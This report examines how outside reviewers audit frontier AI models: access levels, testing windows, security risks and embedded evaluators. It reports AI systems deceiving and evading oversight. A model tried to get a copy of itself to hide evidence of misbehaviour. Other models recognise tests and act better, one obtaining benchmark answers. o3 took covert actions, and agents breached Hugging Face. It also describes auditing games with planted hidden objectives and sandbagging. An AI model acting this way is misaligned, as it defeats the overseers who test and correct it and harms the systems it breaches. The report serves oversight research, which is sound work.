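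METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI. Its judgement about risk therefore depended partly on the developer's own numbers, and its post does not describe any independent check of them.

OpenAI also told METR about incidents during its internal use of the model. In some, the model had tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and disclosed these cases. But it warned that later models might learn to evade the monitoring, and that a traditional test before release could never rule this out because the relevant evidence is in the company's internal systems.

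Staff interviews can show whether a company follows its own rules, such as whether a manager has overruled the safety team. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to find out who wrote a document and what incentives they had, because both affect how far to trust the document. Interviews may also reveal a habit of cutting corners that nobody would put in writing.

### Access Levels and AI Assurance Levels

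Two papers from January 2026 sort these kinds of access into levels. Charnock and colleagues propose three Access Levels (AL), partly to specify what counts as the "appropriate" access that the European Union's code of practice calls for. They suggest AL1 for a minor update or a model that poses little risk, AL2 for a significant jump in ability, and AL3 for still larger jumps or cases in which the decision to release depends on the results. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AAL), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about the company.

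| Level | Charnock and colleagues: what the evaluator receives | Brundage and colleagues: what the auditor receives and examines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box access to several checkpoints and a helpful-only model, with visible reasoning and the option to turn filters off; limited information; at least 20 business days | Limited assurance: black-box access to several versions of one system, with reasoning and output probabilities; some internal documents and interviews with key staff; a few weeks to a few months |
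| 2 | Adds fine-tuning, output probabilities, filter responses and details of internal test methods; at least 20 business days | Moderate assurance: grey-box access to key systems; samples of training logs, records of decisions and past incidents; interviews across the company; months |
| 3 | Adds internal activity, gradients, full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data; more than 20 business days | High assurance: white-box access to all models; power to examine any system, process or decision; continuous monitoring over several years |
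| 4 | No equivalent | Very high assurance: checks on computing hardware, tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice; continuous |

Levels with the same number are not equivalent. A company could provide everything in AL3 for one model and still fall far short of AAL-3, which requires access to all of its models and decisions. The basic terms also vary. Casper and colleagues count all fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues treat ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box. A developer that reports "grey-box access" should therefore list exactly what it provided. Judging by METR's list of what OpenAI provided for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model access resembles AL1, since the list includes neither fine-tuning nor output probabilities.

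Brundage and colleagues describe what an audit at each assurance level could reveal. An AAL-1 audit might find that a model can write working attack code, or that a company's documents contradict its stated policy. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat a sample of the company's internal tests and could discover that the company had published only the favourable results. An AAL-3 auditor should notice a large training run that the company had not disclosed. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 might one day help verify an agreement between the United States and China.

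They estimated, with what they called very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and possibly several million dollars a year at the top two levels. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 and thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 if companies and funders invested soon.

The assurance levels cover the company as well as the model to guard against abstraction errors, where a sound finding about one part is misleading about the whole. A developer has many models at any time, including research versions, versions customised for particular clients, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Auditors may find that the best-known product is well controlled but miss a more dangerous one that only staff use.

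Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may carry it out when a program splits the request into harmless-looking steps. A company may also protect its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly, and a thief who stole them could avoid every safeguard the auditor had tested.

These are good reasons to audit the whole company as well as the model. But another team can repeat a model test and compare the scores, while an auditor's judgement about management or culture is much harder to repeat, particularly when the evidence is confidential. A company-wide audit therefore needs model tests too, and it requires more trust in the auditors.

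### How long reviewers get

According to Charnock and colleagues, reviewers who have one to three weeks with a model can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses. They usually don't have time to design new tests, build the software that lets a model attempt long tasks, or repeat runs that failed for technical reasons. Short reviews therefore tend to underestimate what a model can do.

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the periods that developers and evaluators have made public. An AI model did much of the research and the compiler only spot-checked it, so the details need some caution. Many companies disclose no dates at all, which means that the examples below may not be typical.

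| Model and release date | Reviewer | Reported time before release |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of testing; first checkpoint on 10 July |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access from 22 September |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
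| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days from 13 November |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, 2–9 April |

The GPT-5 review had the longest documented window among recent models. Four weeks, or 20 working days, passed between METR's first checkpoint and the release. That only just reached the minimum considered appropriate for most such evaluations under the European code. METR spent three of the four weeks testing and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the launch. OpenAI also supplied full reasoning traces and background information, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*.

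Testing windows have not grown steadily since then. The most recent dated window in the collection, SecureBio's for GPT-5.5, lasted eight days, only six of them weekdays. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol lists what OpenAI supplied but not how long the test lasted.

Apollo Research had little time to review Claude Opus 4.6. It received a first checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and the model launched on 5 February. Apollo decided that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Declining to give one was more useful to readers than a weak test that appeared to clear the model. The system card would have been misleading if it had mentioned only Apollo's early access.

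When a launch date leaves little time for review, Charnock and colleagues suggest that richer information can save some of it, because reviewers who receive the company's documents do not have to work everything out themselves. Access to output probabilities can also reduce the number of runs reviewers need. But these measures cannot give reviewers the time to invent a test for a danger that nobody has measured before.

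### When the tested checkpoint is not the released model

A longer review often has to start with an early checkpoint, so the reviewer may thoroughly test a version that nobody will use. A reassuring result from that checkpoint loses more of its value than an alarming one, because the model may gain dangerous abilities in later training but probably won't lose them unless the developer deliberately removes them. For example, a model that could not help with a cyberattack at the early checkpoint may have learned to by release. Findings about behaviour are especially likely to become outdated, because a small amount of further training can change how often a model deceives or refuses.

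METR had seven days with an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. METR received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so further training could not make its results out of date, though later changes to the product still could. A sensible arrangement would give reviewers an early checkpoint for designing and testing their methods, then a few days with the final version to repeat the most important tests. The developer would have to finish training early enough to allow those days before release.

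Reviewers also need a way to confirm that they tested the model the public receives. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors develop statistical signatures for this at AAL-2. An auditor could, for example, send the same prompts many times to the tested model and the public one, and check whether the answers follow the same pattern. A match would be good evidence that the models are the same, although a limited sample could miss a small difference. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to be able to compare old and new weights to check whether an attempted repair worked.

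After release, reviewers benefit from keeping access to the exact version they tested. Without it, nobody can repeat the experiment once the company replaces the model, and disputes over the result may go unresolved.

### The security objection

Thieves can also exploit the access given to a reviewer. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, examines this danger. It draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project, and companies like Google have an interest in how much access others come to expect.

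The most serious risk is theft of the weights. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. The leak is a strong argument against sending copies of secret weights to many people, but a much weaker one against letting a reviewer study them on the developer's own machines.

Trade secrets are harder to contain because a reviewer can remember them. Evaluators who work for several companies may pass on a training technique without meaning to. Even output probabilities can reveal information about a model's size and design. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. One of the taskforce's own examples supports this, as American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing secrets about the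 company's AI computing systems.

Customer data can be exposed too. Someone investigating an incident may need records of real conversations, and privacy law restricts access to some of them. The taskforce describes how attackers in 2025 stole login tokens from Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records, and used the tokens to copy large amounts of data. Attackers could use a reviewer's account in a similar way. A dishonest evaluator could also use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack.

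Hurel and colleagues rate the risks of different kinds of access as low, medium or high. Reading the model's internals carries a high risk of theft, and permission to change them carries a high risk of tampering. Ordinary queries are safer overall, but they still carry a high risk that someone will find and misuse a way around the safeguards. They also allow "distillation", in which someone trains a copy on the original's answers. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and some of the threats hypothetical. Most of their real examples did not involve safety reviewers, so the report is better evidence of what could go wrong than of how often it does.

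The technical solutions start with keeping the weights on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues describe an interface through which reviewers could run white-box analyses there and receive only the results, which they call "de facto" white-box access. Reviewers could first write their programs using a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one. It is hard to decide which results are safe to return, because some combinations of internal values would let a reviewer reconstruct the weights.

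Another option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that keeps data and programs hidden even from the machine's owner. The reviewer's test can run on the company's model there without either side seeing the other's secrets. The non-profit OpenMined has tried such a system with Anthropic and the British institute, but when Brundage and colleagues wrote, it had done so only on small models that were not in commercial use.

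Where remote access is too limited, reviewers can work in a secure room at the company, and a few now work there with access closer to an employee's. There is a precedent in nuclear inspection, where the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit sensitive sites. International agreements back these inspectors, but AI reviewers usually depend on a contract with the company they examine.

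The taskforce's other technical measures are standard computer security practice. Reviewers should log in with hardware keys, see only what their task requires, and lose access automatically when the work ends. Contracts can require them to destroy data afterwards, report breaches, and tell the developer about any dangerous ability they find within a set number of hours. Contracts can also forbid reviewers from collecting the model's answers for distillation. In return, the taskforce proposes legal protection for research done in good faith.

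All of this takes staff time, because someone has to build the secure environment, vet the visitors and answer their questions. This is the most practical objection and perhaps the hardest to remove. Standard terms would save each company from negotiating from scratch, and a single contact person would reduce interruptions. Charnock and colleagues conclude that AL2 is already within reach of the leading companies. That seems right for fine-tuning and output probabilities, since several developers have offered them before. But the risks grow as models become more capable. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI began encrypting checkpoints and tightened access controls even for its own staff, so outside reviewers can hardly expect looser rules.

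Some security measures can also weaken the review. Hurel and colleagues want reviewers' sessions logged and developers to check the pattern of queries for signs of copying. Brundage and colleagues want to prevent the company from watching the tests, because it could otherwise train its next model to pass them. Both concerns are reasonable. An independent body could hold the logs and open them only if somebody suspected a breach. This would protect the tests but delay the discovery of some thefts.

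## How much access reviewers need: the evidence

To judge whether deeper access is worth the security risk, a company needs to know how much that access improves a review. Until recently, people mostly argued about this without measuring it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured the effect by simulating audits with different resources. Other researchers have planted hidden behaviours in models and tested who could find them. The results suggest that querying a model is enough to answer some questions, but is least reliable when the model or its developer may be hiding something.

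### Simulating an audit

Goyal and colleagues varied how much access, data and compute a simulated auditor had. At the lowest level of access, the auditor saw only the model's final answer. The next level added the model's numerical confidence in that answer, and further levels added the model's hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its computation), starting with the one nearest the output. Data was the number of queries the auditor could use, and compute was the size of the auditor's own analysis tool, measured in adjustable parameters.

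The tool was a probe, a small neural network that took in whatever the resources allowed and produced a verdict, for example that an answer was a lie. The researchers trained it on cases where they knew the truth and scored it on new ones. They ran each combination of resources 64 times with different random choices, then looked for combinations that scored equally well.

For two of the tasks, the score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen lie as more likely to be a lie than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

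| Task | Models audited | Queries | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detecting manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | Access to the model's internals |
| Detecting lies | 4 large language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | The hidden layer nearest the output |

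A fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a lending model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another, the gap is 15 percentage points. A larger probe reduced the average error in estimating the gap by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the error by 4 to 10 points. More access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, and the auditor's main problem is a small sample, which seeing the hidden layers does not enlarge. An auditor who simply compares 50 answers from each group has a standard error of up to 10 points (√(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.10).

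In the manipulation task, the auditor sends one input and a dishonest developer returns the model's response to a different one. A bank hiding discrimination, for example, might report the decision on a similar applicant whom the model treated better. With yes-or-no answers alone, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe, because "yes" is a plausible answer to almost any input. Averaged over the amounts of data and compute, the model's confidence score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the layer nearest the input 0.05, and the middle layer almost nothing. Together, these gains bring the average to about 0.69, which is far from reliable. Using more than about 100 queries per model brought little further improvement.

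The lie-detection experiment used recorded conversations with language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. In each conversation, a user asked whether a simple statement was true, and in some of them the model was instructed to deceive. An answer counted as a lie if the model got the statement wrong with that instruction but right without it. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instruction. With 3,000 conversations and a small probe, the reply text alone gave an AUROC between 0.78 (Mistral) and 0.91 (Google). Access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

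The probes did worse on other kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on to 0.67 on new kinds. In one new setting, models lied by choosing a wrong answer when the user stated a harmful purpose, and the probes for Meta's and Mistral's models did no better than guessing. More training data often made the results on new kinds of lie worse, perhaps because the probes had partly learned to recognise an instruction to deceive.

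### When one resource can replace another

An auditor with less of one resource can sometimes reach the same score with more of another. In the lie-detection task, a large probe that used the reply text and the model's word probabilities scored 0.87 with 1,000 conversations. With the text alone, it needed 3,000 conversations to score 0.86. So a company that withheld word probabilities could roughly compensate by supplying three times as many conversations.

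Access to hidden layers was harder to replace with more data. On average, 3,000 conversations with text and word probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.90, while 100 conversations with one hidden layer gave 0.92. For Mistral's model, however, more data could make up for the missing layers. An access rule based on tests of one model could therefore require too much or too little access to another.

This lets companies and auditors negotiate. For a fairness audit, a company that refuses internal access could offer more queries instead, and the auditor would lose little. The same offer would be almost useless to an auditor checking whether the company's answers were genuine. Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify a combination of access, data and compute for each purpose, which seems more sensible than one access level for every audit.

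Their exact exchange rates are less useful, because the simulations were simple. The classifiers in the fairness and manipulation tasks had five inputs and 56 hidden units each, while a large language model has billions of weights. The simulated auditor could not choose its next question based on the last answer, as human testers do. It also learned from examples with known answers, which a real auditor looking for a new kind of deception would not have. The researchers did not test access to training data, company documents or logs. They describe the scores as a lower bound on what auditors could achieve, since better methods might get more from the same resources.

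### The hidden-objectives game

Human auditors faced a more realistic test in 2025. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue and conceal an aim related to reward hacking, which means getting high marks in training without doing what the developers wanted. Four teams who did not know the aim then tried to identify it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams in the game found the aim that the model had learned to hide. Goyal and colleagues add that the successful teams had access to the weights and training data, while the team limited to an API did not find the aim. The game shows that people can uncover a hidden aim, at least when they have deep access to the model.

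The game is weaker evidence that the API team failed because of its limited access. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail anyway, there would be a one in four chance that it was the API team. The game also does not show how much the weights helped compared with the training data. *AI Deception* (2025) describes searching the training data, querying the model and examining its internals as complementary methods, and describes combining them as a largely unsolved problem.

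The researchers had also planted the aim themselves. Hidden behaviour that arises by accident in ordinary training may be easier or harder to find, and according to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether tools that work on planted behaviours also work on natural ones.

The game also did not include innocent models to test for false alarms. Charnock and colleagues expect wider access to reduce false alarms, because reviewers can repeat tests and have more context. However, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) mixed innocent models with models that underperformed on purpose, and reviewers with internal access classified only one of five models correctly. They classified two of five correctly once they could also train the models.

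### Better access without better results

Auditing games with human teams are slow, and a team that knows the answer cannot play again, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They made 56 versions of an open-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained each version not to admit its behaviour. The agent could chat with each version and use one other tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

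With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools sent the model many varied prompts in unusual formats, such as raw text for it to continue, and raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Tools for examining or altering the model's internals were less effective. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the versions that were easiest to audit, but on versions with stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone.

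One of the hidden behaviours was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when the model discussed particular laws. In one version, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. A tool that breaks the model's internal activity into recognisable concepts raised this to 8, because it picked up concepts about regulation, so the agent knew what to ask about. But two of the prompting tools each raised it to 15.

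The agent often failed to use good evidence. It sometimes ignored a helpful tool, followed a false lead, or saw a relevant clue without working out what it meant. A more capable auditor might get more from the same access. Even so, the experiment counts against the assumption that a reviewer who can see inside a model will learn more about it. Reviewers also need tools that make the internal data usable, and time to learn those tools.

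The prompting tools succeeded, but some of them need control over the exact text that enters the model. Commercial chat services often do not allow this, so an ordinary customer account may not be enough. A developer could give reviewers this control without revealing the weights.

### How many runs it takes to find a rare fault

Even a good test may miss a fault if the reviewer runs it too few times. If a fault appears with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a fault that appears once in 1,000 runs, a reviewer has about a 26% chance of seeing it in 300 runs (1 − 0.999^300) and needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance (ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995).

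A reviewer who completes 300 runs without a failure can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. Even at 1 in 1,000, a service that handled a million similar tasks a day would produce about 1,000 failures daily. A reviewer can easily run 3,000 short questions, but 3,000 tasks that each take an agent several hours may not fit into a review of one or two weeks.

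The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that each has the same chance of failure. Repeating a scenario can break this assumption. Suppose one scenario in 1,000 always causes the fault and the others never do. A reviewer who tries 30 scenarios ten times each completes 300 runs but has only a 3% chance of finding the fault (1 − 0.999^30). Trying new scenarios would help this reviewer much more than repeating the same ones.

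The calculation also assumes that the model fails as often in tests as in ordinary use. Suppose it recognises nine in ten tests as tests and never fails in those. The failure rate during testing drops to one in 10,000, and 3,000 runs then have a 26% chance of finding the fault.

### When models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2025) used the term after noticing that some models, especially versions of Anthropic's Claude, identified its scenarios as tests of their behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute calls it a key issue for such tests. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so a clean result from queries alone may mean either that the model is safe or that it detected the test.

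Tests can also overstate how harmful a model is, because it may do something harmful after working out that the situation is simulated and nobody will get hurt. In tests of ability, a model may underperform on purpose or exploit the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and obtained the answers.

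*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The models had to classify 413 records of tests and 333 of real conversations or coding sessions. Their AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest one tested from each company scored higher than its older ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. All three companies have since released newer models.

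Li and colleagues asked the models whether they were being tested, so the scores measure what a model can recognise when prompted, not how often it thinks about testing unprompted. The scores also depend on the models answering honestly, which nobody has tested. The records of real use came from public collections, which may differ from a company's actual traffic.

Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported research showing that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within months. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reported that Neo Research, the laboratory behind the finding, named Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among these models.

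A model's ability to recognise a test matters most if it changes what the model does, and this effect varies between models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's models on a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but reduced cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The comparison covers a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

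Anthropic's own measure of evaluation awareness uses the model's internals. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored them from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

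Cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimated how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is reasonable, because a reader who knows only the 43% figure cannot tell whether the model would misbehave slightly more often in ordinary use or several times as often.

Apollo's outside review of Claude Opus 4.6 ended without a formal assessment, partly because the testing window was short. According to the commentary *when the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, the model's evaluation awareness was also too high for Apollo to produce meaningful results. The commentator complains that Anthropic treated this as a footnote. It deserved more prominence, because an experienced evaluator had found its usual tests uninformative for that model.

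### The case for looking inside

Reviewers can look for evaluation awareness in a model's chain of thought, but they will find only what the model puts into words. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than its predecessor, but thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. Fewer mentions are therefore not good evidence that a model recognises fewer tests.

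Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) argues that outside reviewers need access to models' internals for this reason. Its best example of the gap between what a model says and what its internals show comes from Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview. The model mentioned being tested in 0.8% of cases, while tools that read its internal activity found unspoken awareness in 6.5%. Another method, which translates internal activity into text, found signs of unspoken awareness in 16%, so the estimate depends heavily on the tool used.

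Apollo also had evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. In a joint project with OpenAI, researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and measured how often it then took covert actions, meaning it secretly did something it should not. When they removed reasoning about being tested, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A reviewer who could only send prompts could not have run this experiment.

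Apollo asks for outside reviewers to receive, at minimum, the raw chain of thought, permission to fine-tune, versions with fewer safeguards, and access to the model's internal activity. It also wants them to be able to suppress the internal signals associated with recognising a test, as some developers can. When Anthropic suppressed these signals in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. This suggests that ordinary tests had been too reassuring, although the suppression may also have affected the models in other ways.

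Apollo goes too far when it says reviewers must assume that evaluation awareness materially affects every black-box result. The small change in Fable 5.1 suggests that the effect can be minor. Evaluation awareness also matters less for questions such as fairness gaps, where a model has little reason to behave differently in a test. Apollo's argument is stronger for tests of deception, where reviewers are checking whether the model hides something, and the o3 experiment supports it.

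Its most practical proposal is to give outside reviewers the same kinds of access that a company's own testers used to reach their conclusions, unless the company can show that the reviewers do not need it. This would cost less than building new tools, because the company already has the ones its testers used. Reviewers might still have to do some of the work on the company's premises. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI now supplements fixed tests by monitoring its models during training and internal use, which outsiders can examine only if the company gives them access.

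Goyal and colleagues found that lie detectors failed on unfamiliar lies, and reviewers who get this access should expect some similar problems. A detector built from one set of tests may miss a model's awareness that it is being tested in another. Before relying on a negative result, reviewers should try the detector on kinds of test that its makers did not use to build it.

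## Reviewers who work inside the company

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside reviewers work on their premises, with access to internal systems that few outsiders had seen before. Most people in the field call these reviewers embedded evaluators, though OpenAI prefers "embedded assessors". The change followed growing doubt about how much anyone can learn from a nearly finished model in the days before its release.

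### What tests of a finished model miss

OpenAI gave Apollo Research three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also talked about being tested in 41–51% of samples. Given this and the short testing window, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming*, which summarises its reviews, describes a similar difficulty with Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon in October. Argon misbehaved much less than its predecessors, but it mentioned tests more often, so Apollo had less confidence in the improvement. In one case, the model used its chain of thought to greet the evaluators reading it.

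Longer reviews would help with such puzzles, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes two problems that more time would not solve. Companies use new models internally, often long before release. At that stage a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, might start unmonitored copies of itself or tamper with its successor's training. A review in the week before launch comes too late to prevent either.

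The danger also depends on how the company runs its models, including whether its monitoring software covers every place staff use them and how staff respond to its alarms.

METR had already shown that outsiders can find faults of this kind. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and contain its AI agents, and METR reports several new vulnerabilities. Testing the Claude models alone would probably not have uncovered them. In February and March 2026, METR also ran a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, with those companies' participation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot as an assessment of "rogue deployment", in which agents run inside a company without its knowledge or permission.

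### The breach of Hugging Face

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running broke into systems at Hugging Face. Apollo uses the incident to argue for earlier review. The trouble arose long before the final checkpoint, so even a perfect test of the finished model would have come too late to prevent it.

The point about timing is hard to dispute, but an embedded evaluator might not have prevented the breach. OpenAI's own staff did not prevent it, though they had more access than any outsider is likely to get. A team with fresh assumptions and no launch date to meet might notice what they missed, but only if it was examining the right model at the right time. Apollo also had an interest in the conclusion, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the argument.

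Three outside researchers investigated the breach. They had six days on site, were limited to seven agreed questions, and had no access to the main model involved. OpenAI could redact their report.

Six days may be enough to reconstruct what happened from logs and interviews, but without access to the model the investigators could not rerun the events to see how readily it would do the same again. A company that helps to set the list of questions has some control over which faults become known, and a problem outside the seven questions could go unreported even if the investigators noticed it.

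On 30 September METR's president discussed the breach at a US Senate subcommittee hearing, along with similar incidents across the industry and ways to anticipate more of them. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) stresses that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do. A Senate committee comes closer to a forum in Bovens's sense than a team of researchers does, because it can summon witnesses and propose laws. But it has to rely on outsiders with access, or on the companies, to find out what the agents did.

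### The pledges of September 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the first pledge in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he called for AI companies to slow down. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer and that work on preventing risks needed time to catch up. He asked every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.

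The two proposals are connected. If several companies promise to slow down, each will suspect the others of cheating, and nobody can tell from a released model how quickly its successor is progressing. An evaluator inside the company can see the training runs. Amodei therefore called embedded evaluators the key step in making such promises verifiable. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, described the offer as permanent access to Anthropic's safety practices.

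Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on 12 September. He said independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal company systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). By then, details of the Hugging Face breach had alarmed people in the field.

Neither phrase is precise. A newly hired salesperson and the head of safety research are both employees, but they can open very different files. A company could meet the literal wording of such a pledge and still deny reviewers access to most of what matters.

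### The conditions evaluators asked for

Six days after Altman's promise, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on what embedded evaluation should involve. The AI Evaluator Forum set out five minimum conditions:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. AI companies do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and pay them nothing that depends on their findings.
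2. Each company admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them publish their disagreements with one another and with its staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, their findings and the terms they worked under, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company has a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect certain interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety.
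4. The company does not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, whether through lawsuits or by leaving them without money.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with relevant staff. Data belonging to customers and other third parties is an exception.

The fifth condition defines "employee-like" by reference to the company's own risk assessors, so an evaluator can ask which systems they use and compare that list with what the company has offered.

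The letter's signatories, who signed in a personal capacity, include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Staff of METR and SecureBio also signed, as did the head of Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that has since become one of OpenAI's assessors. Some signatories therefore work for organisations that would benefit from wider embedding of reviewers. But the conditions apply to evaluators as well as companies. An evaluator with a large consulting contract from the company it reviews would not meet the first condition.

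The signatories wanted such conditions written into standards and enforced. As an example, they gave AEF-1, a standard set of terms for outside evaluations, and cited its early use by METR, SecureBio and Transluce. Reviewers can use AEF-1 to describe the conditions they worked under, as Transluce plans to do in its report on OpenAI. This makes reviews easier to compare, but evaluators cannot make a company agree to better terms by adopting a standard on their own.

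OpenAI published its own principles on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company wanted assessors to examine its "safety cases". A safety case is a structured argument that the company manages the risks of some activity adequately. It consists of specific claims that can be tested against evidence, and it has to state its assumptions and the remaining risks. Assessors would ask whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception.

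OpenAI's document covers training and internal use as well as tests of a finished model. It is more cautious than the Forum about access and publication. OpenAI wanted grey-box access for tests of its safeguards and time for developers to fix problems before publication. That delay is reasonable when attackers could learn about an unfixed weakness from the report, but it is less justified when the finding is, for example, that a manager ignored a warning.

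### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reported that Anthropic had brought six people into its offices and given them company equipment. Their access to internal tools and systems nearly equals that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. If these reports are accurate, the arrangement comes close to the Forum's fifth condition.

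The same report notes that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis. Anthropic does have the right to redact some sensitive material, and it removed much of the most informative evidence from the high-access assessment that METR published in November.

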